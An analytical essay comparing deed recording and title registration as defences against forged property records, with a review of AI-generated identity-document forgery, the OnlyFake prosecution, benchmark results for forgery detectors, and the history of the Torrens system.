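# Official Registers and Document Checks as Defenses Against Forged Records

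## Two ways to prove who owns a house

An official register is a public authority's list of who holds some right or status, such as the owners of land in a county or the doctors licensed to practise in a state. There are two ways to check such a fact, and most dealings combine them. One is to look it up in the register. The other is to examine a document that the other party provides, such as a deed or certificate, and decide whether to believe it.

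Land ownership is a good place to compare official registers and document checks, because governments have run land offices on both plans for more than a century. Under deed recording, which most of the United States uses, a public office files deeds but does not decide who owns the land. A deed is a signed document that transfers land, or a right over it, from one person to another. Under title registration, which England and Wales use, the entry in an official register, not the deed, makes someone the owner. The best-known version, the Torrens system, began in South Australia in 1858. An ordinary house sale works quite differently under the two plans, though the buyer may hardly notice.

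### A sale under deed recording

Ruth owns a house in Richmond, Virginia, and Daniel wants to buy it with a mortgage. Ruth hires a real estate agent, who advertises the house and finds Daniel. Probably nobody has asked Ruth for identification yet. In *Deed Fraud Study Final Report*, a study for the Virginia legislature, Jones, Raymond and colleagues (2025) write that in most sales the first identity check comes at the closing, when the parties sign and the money moves. The real estate agents on the study's advisory group opposed a duty to check earlier. They said they lack the training and tools, and that vouching for a seller's legal authority to sell might count as practising law without a licence.

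A settlement agent, also called a closing agent and often a lawyer or a title company, checks whether Ruth owns the house. The agent searches the county's land records for the deed by which Ruth got the house, then for the deed by which the previous owner got it, and so on back. Lawyers call this sequence the chain of title. Moss and Beck (2022), in *What is the issue with land registration?*, stress that each deed is evidence of one transaction and does not by itself prove ownership, so somebody has to reinterpret the whole chain at every sale. The search can show that a person with Ruth's name appears to own the house, but not that the woman selling it is that person.

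That job goes to a notary, someone with a state commission to witness official acts. Ruth appears before the notary and declares that the signature on the deed is hers, though she need not have signed in the notary's presence. The notary then attaches a certificate, called the acknowledgment, certifying that the person who appeared is who she claims to be and that the signature is hers. In Virginia an ordinary notary checks identity by looking at a passport, a driver's license or a similar document, or by relying on a credible witness who knows the signer.

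The notary does not search the land records or certify that Ruth owns the house or that the deed is legally valid. Under California's *Civil Code section 1189*, every acknowledgment must carry a boxed notice that the officer "verifies only the identity of the individual who signed the document". The requirement dates from a 2014 law, according to the California Secretary of State, and it suggests that people had thought the stamp proved more than it did. Still, Jones and colleagues note that in many sales the notary is the first and only person to verify the seller's identity, and that Virginia does not require its notaries to take any training or test.

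Daniel's lender requires title insurance as well as the search and the stamp before it will release the money. This is a private policy that pays if the insured's ownership or mortgage proves defective. Borrowers usually have to buy the lender's policy, which protects only the lender, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is lender's title insurance?*. Daniel can buy a separate owner's policy, which the CFPB's *What is owner's title insurance?* describes as protection against claims from before the purchase, such as a previous owner's unpaid taxes. The economist Cameron Murray, in Firstlinks' *Why our Torrens title property system hasn't been adopted elsewhere* (2025), puts the usual cost at about half a percent of the price. Stewart's *Underwriting Manual*, a title insurer's guide for the people who issue its policies, lists forgeries among the hidden risks the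 insurer takes on under a policy and calls them "always fatal to a title".

At the closing Ruth hands over the signed deed, the lender's money goes to her, and as between the two of them Daniel now owns the house. The settlement agent then sends the deed to the recorder, the official who files deeds for the county. (In Virginia this is the clerk of the circuit court, and other states have a register of deeds.)

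Buyers file deeds that have already transferred ownership to protect themselves in case the seller sells the house again. *Recording Acts*, Grimmelmann's chapter in an open law casebook, describes a seller who sells the same land to one person on Tuesday and to another on Wednesday. The second buyer has no way of finding the first, and the first does not know that there is anyone to warn. If the law treats everyone as knowing what is on file, and leaves a buyer who failed to file exposed to later buyers, people will file their deeds and check the files before they pay. Lenders can also check the files to see whether the house is available as security.

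### Why the recorder files a deed that may be false

The recorder who receives Daniel's deed checks its form. California's *Government Code section 27201* requires the recorder to accept a document that the law allows people to record if it contains enough information to index, meets the recording rules and will reproduce legibly. The recorder may not refuse it for lack of legal sufficiency. *Deed Fraud Information and Resources*, from the register of deeds in Guilford County, North Carolina, describes much the same routine. The office typically checks that a notary has acknowledged the deed and that it meets the formal requirements, but takes no responsibility for its authenticity. Virginia's clerks must file a deed that looks complete even when they suspect fraud. So the recorder relies on the notary's certificate and the notary relies on a driver's license, but neither checks whether the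 signer owned the land.

A recording office has little reason to investigate each deed, because recording a deed does not decide who owns the house. St. Clair County, Illinois, and the New Hampshire Register of Deeds Association (2026) both tell worried homeowners that filing a deed does not by itself transfer ownership and that the courts settle any dispute.

There are also practical reasons. Jones and colleagues' advisory group generally favored letting Virginia's clerks delay or refuse suspicious deeds, but the dissent came from the clerks, who feared extra work and uneven practice across 120 offices. Many clerks have no legal background. Some states allow refusal anyway. Since September 2025, a Texas clerk who believes in good faith that a document is fraudulent may hold it while consulting prosecutors, and may refuse it if they agree or if the filer does not supply further information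 the clerk requests. North Carolina also permits refusal after consultation with the district attorney.

If a stranger forges Ruth's signature and gets the deed on file, property law protects her, because a forged deed transfers no ownership. The New York Court of Appeals applied this rule in *Faison v Lewis* (2015), a case about a three-family house in Brooklyn that a brother and sister had inherited. The sister's daughter recorded a deed that purported to give her the brother's half, and years later she borrowed $269,332 from Bank of America against the property. The brother's daughter sued, alleging that her father's signature was forged. The lower courts had dismissed her claim as too late without trying the facts, so the Court of Appeals assumed that the deed was forged and considered the legal consequences.

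The court held that a forged deed is void from the beginning, so nobody can acquire ownership or a mortgage through it, even if they paid honestly. Quoting an 1899 decision, it said that recording such a deed can add "nothing to its legal efficacy", and the passage of time cannot make it valid. Chief Judge Lippman, dissenting, would have applied the six-year limit for fraud claims, with two years from discovery of the fraud as the alternative. If someone instead tricks the true owner into signing a real deed, that deed is only voidable, meaning it transfers ownership until a court sets it aside, and a later honest buyer may be safe.

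The court cited decisions from Maryland, Georgia, Oregon and several other states that agreed, and Sterk, in *Title Theft*, finds that American property doctrine generally protects the true owner even against unsuspecting purchasers. But recording a forged deed gives it what Jones and colleagues call "the appearance of legitimacy and legal effect", so Ruth would still own her house but would have to go to court to clear the record. Sterk says victims find the costs and delays hard to bear.

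Under this rule, Daniel may still not own the house if someone forged a deed three sales earlier, even when his settlement agent makes no mistakes in the search and the notary confirms that the seller is the real Ruth.

### The same sale under title registration

If the house is in Leeds instead, Daniel and Ruth each hire a conveyancer, a solicitor or other professional legally authorized to handle property transfers. One search of the register kept by HM Land Registry, the land office for England and Wales, shows the owner and any mortgage, so Daniel's conveyancer does not need to reconstruct a chain of deeds. The conveyancer still makes some other inquiries because a few rights can bind a buyer without appearing in the register.

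Ruth signs a transfer, usually without a notary. Her conveyancer should already have confirmed that she is Ruth. According to HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 67*, the registry relies on the steps that conveyancers take to verify their clients. When Daniel's conveyancer applies to register the sale, the application must identify the conveyancer who acted for each side, or otherwise account for the identity of anyone who had no conveyancer. The registry is most concerned with the seller, because in most frauds the supposed seller is the dishonest one. The registrar, the official in charge of the register, can ask for more evidence, often without explaining why, and can cancel the application if it does not arrive.

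Daniel has paid, but he becomes the legal owner only when the registrar enters his name. The lender is waiting too, because its mortgage also needs an entry. Moss and Beck explain that a register of deeds contains the evidence of ownership and leaves each reader to work out who owns the property, while a register of titles states who owns it without the evidence. The registrar interprets the transaction once, and later buyers rely on that interpretation.

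This changes the effect of a forgery. Suppose an impostor sells Ruth's house and the registrar, deceived, enters Daniel as owner. The government's *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* (2002) address this case: the legal estate, meaning formal ownership, passes to the person on the register even if the transfer was forged. Colby, in *Land registration in retrospect*, adds that English titles are not indefeasible (beyond all challenge) and the courts can correct the register. Whether Ruth gets the house back or receives compensation depends on further rules. But on registration she loses legal ownership through a document that would have had no legal effect in New York. Moss and Beck count this as a real drawback of the system, and they note that France, South Africa and the Netherlands manage with registers of deeds.

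### Genuine, true and current

In both sales, somebody looks at a document and decides whether to trust it. Synthetic forgeries, which are false documents, images, voices or videos made wholly or partly with generative AI, have made that decision harder. Jones and colleagues describe how a fraudster can use an owner's real name and birth date from public data to forge a driver's license on practically any computer, or appear before an online notary on video with the owner's face.

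One defense against forged records is better document authentication, which means deciding whether a document is genuine from the document itself or from marks and signatures attached to it. The other is an authoritative register, a record that the law treats as deciding a fact, so that people consult it instead of weighing papers. HM Land Registry keeps such a register. A Virginia clerk is also a public official, but the clerk's files are not an authoritative register because they are evidence for others to interpret. When false papers cost almost nothing to make, deed recording, the system used in Virginia, makes a forgery easy to file but gives it no legal effect. Title registration, the system HM Land Registry uses, has more checks, but a forgery that gets through them takes effect.

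To answer the question one has to keep apart three things that a relying party may want to know. A document is genuine if it comes from the person or office it appears to come from and nobody has altered it. Its contents are true if they were correct when it was made, and current if they are correct today. Any one of these can hold without the other two:

- **Genuine only.** George C. Parker, a New York con artist of about 1900, made a specialty of selling the Brooklyn Bridge. A deed to the bridge with Parker's own signature would be a genuine Parker deed. He did not own the bridge when he signed, and he never came to own it.
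- **True only.** Ruth loses the deed to her Richmond house and has a fake made to replace it, with every detail right. The paper is a forgery that correctly shows her as the owner. Then she sells to Daniel, and anyone who still takes her for the owner is mistaken.
- **Current only.** On Monday, with the Leeds sale still pending, Daniel forges a letter from the registry confirming that he owns the house. On Friday the registrar enters his name. The letter is as fake as before, it was false when he wrote it, and its contents are now correct.

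The double sale in Grimmelmann's chapter is a common danger. The seller sells the land on Tuesday, then offers it to someone else on Wednesday with a deed that is genuine and was accurate on Monday. Even an expert could not tell from the deed that Tuesday's buyer now owns the land.

Designers of digital documents accept the same limit. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), a specification for credentials that software can check, contains the warning that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." NIST, the US standards agency, likewise defines authenticity as only the property that data came from its purported source. A perfect forgery detector would therefore settle only the first of the three points. The American title search is meant to establish what is true and current, but it relies on old papers, any of which may be forged.

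An authoritative register settles both whether a claim of ownership is true and whether it is current, because the law treats the register's entry as fact for as long as it stands. Daniel's conveyancer in Leeds therefore doesn't need to judge any paper in Ruth's drawer. But the register can't show whether the woman selling the house is the Ruth named in the entry, so the conveyancer still has to check a passport.

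## Judging whether a document is genuine

Someone checking a passport or driver's license for forgery can find out more or less depending on whether they have the document itself or only a picture of it. Many financial institutions accept a scan or photograph when they open an account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026).

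### The card and the picture of the card

Governments make passports and identity cards with materials and printing methods that office equipment can't copy. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) lists secure paper and polycarbonate, laser engraving, several kinds of printing, each with its own texture, and iridescent inks that look grainy and glittery in ordinary light. An examiner holding the card can feel the raised parts, tilt the hologram, read the microprint (text too small for most printers) under a magnifier, and check whether hidden ink glows under an ultraviolet lamp. A forger therefore needs the right materials and machines as well as a good picture. But examiners vary in skill and can't do these checks remotely, as Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) note in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of research on forged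 identity documents.

A picture of a document keeps only part of the evidence. A good flatbed scan preserves microprint and the fine background pattern, but nobody can feel the surface or test the ink. A phone camera adds blur, uneven light, a slanted angle and file compression, which can wipe out the fine printed details too. Video recovers a little of the evidence because it can show a hologram changing as the card moves. Vinogradov cites advice from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's bank regulator, that favors asking customers for a short video of themselves tilting the card.

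It also matters how the picture reached the checker. A forger may print a fake card, or display one on a screen, and photograph it with the bank's app. Researchers call this a presentation attack, and it leaves physical traces such as the dots of a printer or the wavy interference pattern that appears when a camera photographs a screen. In an injection attack the forger feeds a doctored file straight into the upload page or the camera feed. Software that looks for printer dots then has nothing to find, because the forger never printed anything. (A passport's chip avoids the problem, since a reader checks a cryptographic signature instead of the printing, but many remote checks can't read chips.)

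### Signatures, file data and matching dates

To judge a signature, an examiner needs others known to be genuine for comparison. A forger has to reproduce both the shapes of the letters and the fluency of the line, since slow copying tends to leave hesitations and odd pen lifts. A scan keeps the shapes but loses the dents in the paper and the way the ink lies, which are much of what distinguishes a careful tracing from a genuine signature.

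Signatures were weak evidence on deeds long before generative AI. In *Title Litigation*, an article from about 2008, the New York property lawyer Bailey reviewed more than 25 cases of forged deeds and powers of attorney. The forgers had either practiced the victim's signature at length or used tracing devices that could fool even handwriting experts. Bailey blamed many of the losses on notaries, who had often certified signatures without asking for identification or without the signer present.

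Digital files carry metadata, such as the name of the program that saved them. Vinogradov reports that sample images from VerifTools, an underground site that sells fake identity documents, contained traces of ordinary image-editing software. Looking for such traces takes little effort, but a forger can strip out metadata, and honest people remove it without noticing when they send a screenshot, so the absence of traces is little evidence either way. Some AI image generators add a watermark or a hidden record of origin, but Das and colleagues say these may not survive a change of file format.

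A checker can also test whether the details in a document are consistent with each other. A passport repeats the holder's printed name, birth date and passport number in the block of code at the bottom, which includes check digits calculated with a published formula. Issue and expiry dates have to fit the holder's age. According to Bailey, two characters in one corner of New York licenses issued before July 2008 should match the birth year. These checks work almost as well on a photograph, which makes them attractive for remote use. They are also the easiest for a forger to pass automatically, because a program that fills in a template can apply the same rules.

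Receipts, utility bills and bank statements are harder to authenticate than passports. They usually have no hologram or special plastic, and the genuine document is often a file that the customer prints at home. A checker can see whether the sums add up and whether the shop exists, but if the forger's software gets those details right, only the bank's or the utility's own records will expose the fake. According to Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, criminals use scans of convincing fake bills and passports to open bank accounts and to get past checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

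### What generative AI changed

The best figures on the effort behind fake documents and their price come from a criminal case. Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian who ran the website OnlyFake, told Cox that a single high-quality fake once took up to a week to edit by hand. He then built templates, then a site that filled them in automatically, and added generative AI once it became widely available. The fakes sold for about $15.

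Nazarenko pleaded guilty in February 2026. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, OnlyFake offered driver's licenses for all fifty states and passports for the United States and about 56 other countries. Buyers could choose whether a document looked scanned or appeared to be lying on a table, and could order as many as 1,000 at a time. Prosecutors put the total at 10,000 or more documents from about 2021 to 2024.

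That total is probably low. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds, the price of 80,000 documents at $15 each, though some customers may have paid more and the cryptocurrency they paid in may have risen in value. The site's own claims were too high. 404 Media reported in 2024 that OnlyFake claimed to generate up to 20,000 documents a day, twice the prosecutors' minimum for the whole period.

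Much of the fall in price came from ordinary automation, and only part of it from AI, which made the results look more like photographs taken at home. Vinogradov had guessed from published samples that OnlyFake relied mainly on templates and used AI for extras such as portraits and backgrounds, and Nazarenko's account fits that guess.

Vinogradov also tested publicly available image generators on their own, including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano-Banana. When asked to create a document from scratch, they produced garbled text and suspiciously clean cards, and some put a bear on a California driver's license because it is the state's emblem. When given a clean template and asked for a photograph of it on a table, they kept the layout but smoothed the security patterns and deformed the tiny letters. New portraits looked like gray digital photographs rather than the laser engraving on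 a real card.

Vinogradov concluded that people may overestimate the risk of forgeries good enough to satisfy an expert. The conclusion rests on one examiner's reading of selected examples, without error rates, and image generators have improved quickly. Vinogradov also concedes that low resolution, blur and compression hide the defects that an examiner looks for. The result is therefore much less reassuring for a bank that accepts a compressed phone picture than for a conveyancer with a passport in hand.

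How accurately a model can alter text on a document also depends on the language. Das and colleagues made 200 attempts to have a model rewrite a field on an identity document. The characters were correct in 98% of the English fields, 12% of the Chinese ones and 6% of the Bengali ones. Incorrect characters were therefore a useful clue at the time for a reviewer who reads Bengali, but they would not help someone checking an English-language document such as a Virginia license.

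Making a physical card still takes more than a $15 download, though the equipment is ordinary. In July 2025 US border officers searched a car at the Rainbow Bridge, on the Canadian border, and found a laptop, a card printer, blank plastic cards, a scanner and a paper cutter. The driver had used them to make counterfeit identification and later pleaded guilty to possessing device-making equipment, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of New York.

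Das and colleagues collect other reports of AI forgery, including 2024 alerts from the FBI and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit about fake licenses in bank and loan fraud, and an account of North Korean hackers who used AI to forge South Korean military identity cards in 2025. They warn that such reports vary in how much evidence they give. They also quote a figure of about $27 billion for US identity fraud in 2024, but that figure covers all identity fraud and does not show how much involved synthetic forgeries.

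Many remote checks add a selfie or short video, which software compares with the portrait on the card. According to Vinogradov's summary of its 2025 circular, the Singapore regulator warned that criminals can defeat these checks by swapping faces, animating someone else's face, or generating a new one. Video helps because real footage has depth and consistent motion between frames, though compression disturbs those cues. Forgers can also blend two people's portraits into one that passes as either person.

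Even a flawless comparison shows only that the face on the screen resembles the face on the card. An impostor who puts their own portrait on a card in Ruth's name would therefore pass. To catch this, the checker must either spot the altered card or get Ruth's real portrait from a source the impostor doesn't control.

### How well software detects forgeries

A trained detector is software that has learned from many genuine and forged images to tell them apart. It gives each new image a score, and the operator sets the score at which an image counts as a forgery. A stricter setting catches more forgeries but also rejects more honest people. To avoid detection, a forger has to avoid leaving statistical traces, such as a patch where the camera's noise pattern breaks or an edge where new text meets the old background. Some detectors lose those traces by shrinking every image before they examine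 it.

Researchers struggle to test forgery detectors fairly because privacy law keeps real identity documents out of public collections. Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *FantasyID* by designing 362 fictional cards in thirteen styles and ten languages, with real faces and made-up personal details. They printed the cards on plastic, captured each with two phones and an office scanner, and then used AI tools to swap faces or replace text in the images.

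Researchers ran four existing detectors, without further training, on genuine and forged cards. They set each detector to let through 10% of the forgeries in one batch of cards, then tested it on others. The most accurate, MMFusion, rejected 48% of the genuine cards. TruFor rejected 62%, and the other two rejected more than 90%. (The paper treats a genuine card as the "positive" case, so its "false negatives" are genuine cards that were rejected.) MMFusion and TruFor caught nearly all the altered text but let through 28% and 35% of the face swaps, respectively. The face-swapping tool blurs the edge of the new face, which removes the cut-and-paste seam that these detectors look for.

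The same research group then ran a public contest, which Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*. Teams could train their detectors on the invented cards. The organizers tested the detectors on more invented cards and on 20,000 images of real identity documents, some altered with AI, that the teams had never seen. They scored each detector by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses forgeries or flags genuine documents. Six of the 26 teams scored higher than an untuned copy of TruFor.

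The winners, from Sun Yat-sen University in China, scored 0.991 on the invented cards and 0.719 on the real ones. Four of the other five teams also did worse on the real documents. The fifth, from Madrid, scored 0.712 on the invented cards and 0.788 on the real ones, the best score on real documents.

The organizers also altered some real documents using a method that was not in the training set. They tuned an AI text editor on the real documents, used it to change one small field, such as the surname or expiry date, and blended the edges. No team did better than chance on these. Of the contest's tests, this one was the closest to facing a forger whose tools had improved since the detector was built.

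The Chinese team noticed that the contest organizers had saved the genuine training images at a higher compression quality than the forged ones, so a detector could score well by learning to recognize file quality instead of forgery. The team varied the compression during training to prevent this. An Indian team added checks to TruFor for whether the dates of birth, issue and expiry were in a possible order, whether the implied age was plausible, and whether fonts and edges matched. These checks raised its overall score only from 0.706 to 0.709.

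Das and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026, with physical forgeries. They took real card layouts, replaced the faces and text with generative editing, printed 140 fakes on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They mixed these 560 pictures with 136 of genuine documents, and gave them to nine detectors that had never seen the layouts. The detectors included general-purpose AI models and two entries from the DeepID contest, Sunlight, which won it, and EdgeDoc, which came third in detection. Six of the nine did as follows:

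| Detector | Forgeries accepted, standard setting | Genuine rejected, standard setting | Genuine rejected if only 5% of forgeries get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37% | 6% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 18% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 3% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 27% | 38% | 85% |
| Sunlight | 25% | 62% | 94% |
| EdgeDoc | 31% | 76% | 97% |

GPT-5 has the lowest figure of all nine in the last column, but it would still turn away about a third of honest people. Das and colleagues concluded that no model they tested could work as a standalone detector. The sample of genuine cards was small, and the contest entries were trained on digital edits, not printed cards. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are no longer the strongest models, so newer ones may do better.

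Companies that check documents also enter a yearly competition on detecting forged identity cards. *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (2025) describes tests on withheld images from real operations. Detectors are compared by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of forgeries missed equals the share of genuine cards wrongly flagged. Biometric Update reports that the best equal error rate was 11.34% for teams that trained on a shared synthetic dataset and 6.36% on the competition's other track.

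*The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the identity-checking company Incode won both tracks of the 2026 round, with scores of 27.82% and 68.71%. Das and colleagues define this score as a weighted average of the share of genuine documents rejected at three settings, with half the weight on the setting that lets through only 1% of forgeries. By this average, even the winner rejected more than a quarter of genuine documents on the easier track, and more than two thirds when the forgeries came from mixed sources.

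Detectors do much better on the kinds of forgery they were trained on. Das and colleagues cite a system, tested on real cards from four Latin American countries, that needed examples from only 50 people's cards in a new country to reach an equal error rate of 3.1%. But the forgeries in that test were only printed copies and photographs of screens.

### Eighty-six frauds in 4.4 million applications

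Even a much better detector would perform poorly in land registration because fraud is so rare there. HM Land Registry received 4,429,092 applications to create or update entries in 2024–25 and identified 86 as fraudulent, about one in 51,500.

Suppose the registry had a detector that caught 95% of frauds and wrongly flagged 1% of honest applications. It would catch about 82 of the 86 frauds and flag about 44,290 of the 4,429,006 honest applications. Only about one in 540 flagged applications would be fraudulent, so an officer would still have excellent reason to think a flagged application was honest.

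Now cut the false alarms a hundredfold, to 0.01%. The detector still finds 82 frauds but flags only about 443 honest applications, so roughly one flag in six is right. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0018%, or one honest application in 54,000. By contrast, GPT-5 in the test above rejected 32% of genuine cards when set to catch 95% of forgeries. At that rate the registry would flag about 1.4 million applications in order to find the same 82 frauds. (This is only a sense of scale, since most of what the registry receives is not photographs of identity cards.)

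The 86 are only the frauds that somebody noticed, so the true number must be at least that. If it were ten times higher, at 860, about one in 55 flags would be correct for the detector with 1% false alarms, and nearly two in three for the one with 0.01%. The 95% detection rate is also doubtful, because nobody can measure what share of all frauds a detector catches without knowing about the ones it misses. Some frauds also involve no forged paper, such as when someone tricks the true owner into signing.

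Reviewing 44,370 flags at ten minutes each would take about 7,400 hours, or four or five people working full time for a year. A national registry could afford to check that many false alarms, given that this one says it stopped fraudulent applications against more than £59 million worth of property in 2024–25. But if officers only look at the same scan again, they will often find no more than the software did, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of honest files for every fraud will get used to clearing them. An officer would learn far more from ten minutes on the phone with the registered owner, using a number that didn't come with the application.

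Combining two detectors helps only if their errors have different causes. If each falsely flags 1% of honest applications and their errors are unrelated, both will flag the same honest application only 0.01% of the time. Requiring both to flag an application would still catch about 90% of the frauds. But two programs that examine the same blurred photograph are likely to wrongly flag the same honest people.

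A much larger share of a detector's flags are correct where forgery is common. If an online lender gets 10,000 applications and 100 of them include forged documents, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 honest applicants, so nearly half its flags would be right. The lender could reasonably use those flags to decide which applicants must come to a branch.

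### What inspection is still good for

Inspection works without a central record. This matters most for foreign documents, since a notary in Richmond generally can't ask another country's passport office whether a number is valid. Looking at the passport may be the only check available, and the inspector needs to know what a genuine one looks like. The European Union publishes an online reference called PRADO for this purpose, but forgers can use it too. Das and colleagues used its pages as a source of layouts for their test forgeries.

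Bailey's advice to closing lawyers also relies on records more than it first appears. Bailey tells them to check a driver's license on a website that shows whether it is valid, to search the Social Security death index when someone presents a death certificate, and to call the person who granted a power of attorney at a number taken from a reliable document. These checks all use information that the fraudster didn't supply.

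Inspection also makes crude fraud more expensive, at least when the inspector handles the card. The forger then needs a printer and blank cards, and a good examiner will check for microprint and ink that this equipment won't produce. When a photograph of the card is enough, a fake costs about $15, which is a small deterrent.

The work of forging documents may never have deterred land fraud much. Someone who hopes to sell another person's house for hundreds of thousands of pounds can justify a week of skilled handwork, and Bailey's forgers put in the hours without AI. Easier forgery probably makes more difference to frauds that bring in little each and depend on volume, such as opening accounts in bulk, and even a mediocre detector can make those unprofitable.

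The strongest case for inspection is that it produces leads. Das and colleagues describe a study in which Li and colleagues used software trained only on American identity cards to sort 20,448 Canadian ones by visual similarity. The groupings revealed 276 frauds, 222 of which the detectors already in use had missed. A fake that looks fine on its own may share a flaw with many others, which suggests that they came from the same workshop. Vinogradov observed that VerifTools used a fixed set of templates and only a few backgrounds, so an investigator could link its fakes to one another. This may get harder if generators start making every image different.

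Leads of this kind help the police after a fraud, and help a bank that sees thousands of cards a day. They are less useful to a land registrar who has a single application and must decide whether to enter a new owner. HM Land Registry describes two frauds on the page with its 2024–25 figures, and doesn't mention a flaw in the documents in either case. One was an application to transfer a £360,000 bungalow, and the other an application to register a £200,000 mortgage on a terraced house. The registry canceled each application after the real owner said they knew nothing about it.

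## When the register itself decides who owns

In both of those cases the fraudster had to ask the registry to change an entry, which gave the registry a chance to check with the owner. Showing a forged deed to a buyer would not have been enough, because no deed by itself makes anyone the legal owner of registered land in England and Wales.

In England the register decides who owns land, while a Virginia clerk's files are only evidence of who owns it. You can tell which kind a record is by asking what would happen if it contained a mistake. A birth register is evidence, so a clerk who writes down the wrong date does not change the child's birthday. New York's deed files are also evidence, so the court in *Faison v Lewis* could disregard a recorded deed once it assumed that the signature was false. But an English entry based on a forged transfer is still accurate, because the law makes legal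 ownership depend on the entry.

Carruthers (2015), in *A Tangled Web Indeed*, distinguishes positive systems, in which the state guarantees that the register is conclusive, from negative ones, in which ordinary property law still applies and filing a void deed does not make it valid. England and Wales and all the Australian states and territories have positive systems.

### What Torrens changed in 1858

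The Australian system began with Robert Torrens, a customs official who won a seat in South Australia's parliament in 1857 and introduced a land bill about three months later. He objected that every owner's title derived from the one before it, as Croucher (2008) recounts in *Delenda Est Carthago!*. He cited an estate in South Australia that a bankruptcy court in India had sold off for an insolvent owner. Buyers built houses, a chapel, a school and a bishop's palace there. The Supreme Court of South Australia then ruled that the land belonged to the dead owner's heir, who received land worth about £1,600 with at least £12,000 worth of other people's buildings on it.

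Nobody in that story had forged anything. Torrens was campaigning and bought a good deal of land himself, so he had reasons to pick alarming cases. But a flaw of this kind hurts a buyer just as a forgery three sales back would, and the same remedy fixes both.

The bill became law on 27 January 1858. Torrens said he had borrowed the idea from the way people transferred ownership of ships, but the Museum of Australian Democracy's *Real Property or 'Torrens Title' Act 1858 (SA)* credits the law's main features to Ulrich Hübbe, who brought them from his native Germany. South Australia's Registrar-General stated the central rule in the 1861 *Registrar-General's Report*: "Entry in the register, and that alone transfers or encumbers property". The papers the parties signed only authorized the registrar to make the entry.

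Unlike Daniel in Richmond, a South Australian buyer with a signed transfer did not yet own the land. The seller had to surrender the old certificate of title to the registrar, who canceled it and wrote a new page naming the buyer. The buyer then held the land as if the Crown had granted it to them directly, so the next buyer did not have to trace earlier owners. Garfield Barwick, an Australian chief justice, later described the Torrens system as "title by registration" and not "registration of title".

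Government solicitors still had to examine the old deeds once, when an owner applied to bring land into the system and handed them all in. The land office advertised the application and wrote to the occupier and to any earlier owners it could identify. Anyone with a competing claim could lodge a caveat, a formal objection that stopped the process until the objector withdrew it or the Supreme Court gave a direction. If nobody objected in time, the office stamped the deeds as canceled, put them away in a labeled bag, and issued a certificate of title.

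The Registrar-General reported that 1,500 estates had gone through this at an average cost of about £3, usually within two months, and set that against estimates of £150 to £200 for a rival scheme in England. (The comparison comes from the man in charge of the cheaper one.)

### Mirror, curtain and insurance

In 1957 Theodore Ruoff, an English land registry official, reduced the Torrens system to three principles. The New South Wales Law Reform Commission's *Torrens Title* (1989) used them to judge how well two Australian states were doing. The principles are easiest to understand by seeing how each applies when a stranger offers to sell Daniel the house in Leeds and shows him a forged deed from Ruth.

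Under the mirror principle, the register accurately and completely reflects the facts that matter to the title. Daniel's conveyancer looks up the house and finds Ruth's name, not the stranger's. Nobody has to decide whether the deed is forged, or use the detectors that struggled with blurred photographs, because even a genuine deed from Ruth would not have made the stranger the legal owner.

Under the curtain principle, a buyer need not investigate the history behind the entry. Suppose that twenty years ago the registrar accepted a forgery and entered the forger as owner. The forger then sold to an honest buyer, who sold to Ruth. In Richmond, Daniel could lose the house because of that forgery. Under a Torrens system he doesn't have to look for it, because the law spares buyers "the trouble and expense of going behind the register", as Britain's Privy Council put it in 1891. A fraudster therefore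 gains little by forging old deeds. But a buyer who relies on the register won't see a forgery that has already reached it.

The insurance principle is that the state compensates people who lose through a flaw in the register. It would not help Daniel if he simply paid the stranger without looking at the register. The grounds for compensation in New South Wales in 1989 covered people who had lost land or an interest in it, and people who had suffered loss from a mistake by the land office or from the registration of somebody else. A man who paid for a worthless piece of paper had done neither. The principle matters when a forged transfer gets past the registrar and the real owner loses out. (Who ends up with the land then depends on whether the law protects the innocent new owner immediately or only the next buyer.)

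A register can decide who owns land without insuring anyone. Torrens's early drafts contained no compensation scheme. He added one late in 1857, when the legal profession was warning that the new law would confiscate people's land without redress. When the New South Wales Law Reform Commission wrote about the subject, several countries, including Austria, Malaysia and Sudan, were registering titles without compensation.

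Ruoff also thought insurance should let a registry check less. Staff could spend their time on common risks, and the registry could pay for losses from uncommon ones. New South Wales followed this reasoning in 1979, when it let the registrar presume that people signing under a power of attorney had the authority they claimed. Victoria's office dropped checks on signatures, although it would still stop a document if the signature contained an extra given name. This is sensible as long as paying for frauds costs less than preventing them, so the costs need to be compared again if forged signatures and identity papers become more common.

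### The certificate in the drawer

Torrens kept one feature of the old design. The registrar made out every certificate of title twice, bound one copy into the register, and gave the other to the owner. The owner had to hand this copy back before the registrar would register a buyer, and produce it so that the registrar could note a mortgage on it.

The owner's copy therefore served as both a receipt and a kind of key. Titles Queensland's *Paper certificates of title* (2023) explains that a certificate was only evidence of the register's entries on the day of issue and did not conclusively prove ownership. But people treated it as they had long treated title deeds, as the document that mattered. Lenders kept it until the borrower repaid the loan, and in Queensland leaving it with a lender could itself create a mortgage.

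In 1861 the Registrar-General complained that bankers lent money against old title deeds, generally without examining them closely, though they knew that people often kept the deeds to land they no longer owned. Borrowers liked the privacy, and some paid 20 or 30 percent interest for it when a registered mortgage would have cost 8 or 10 percent.

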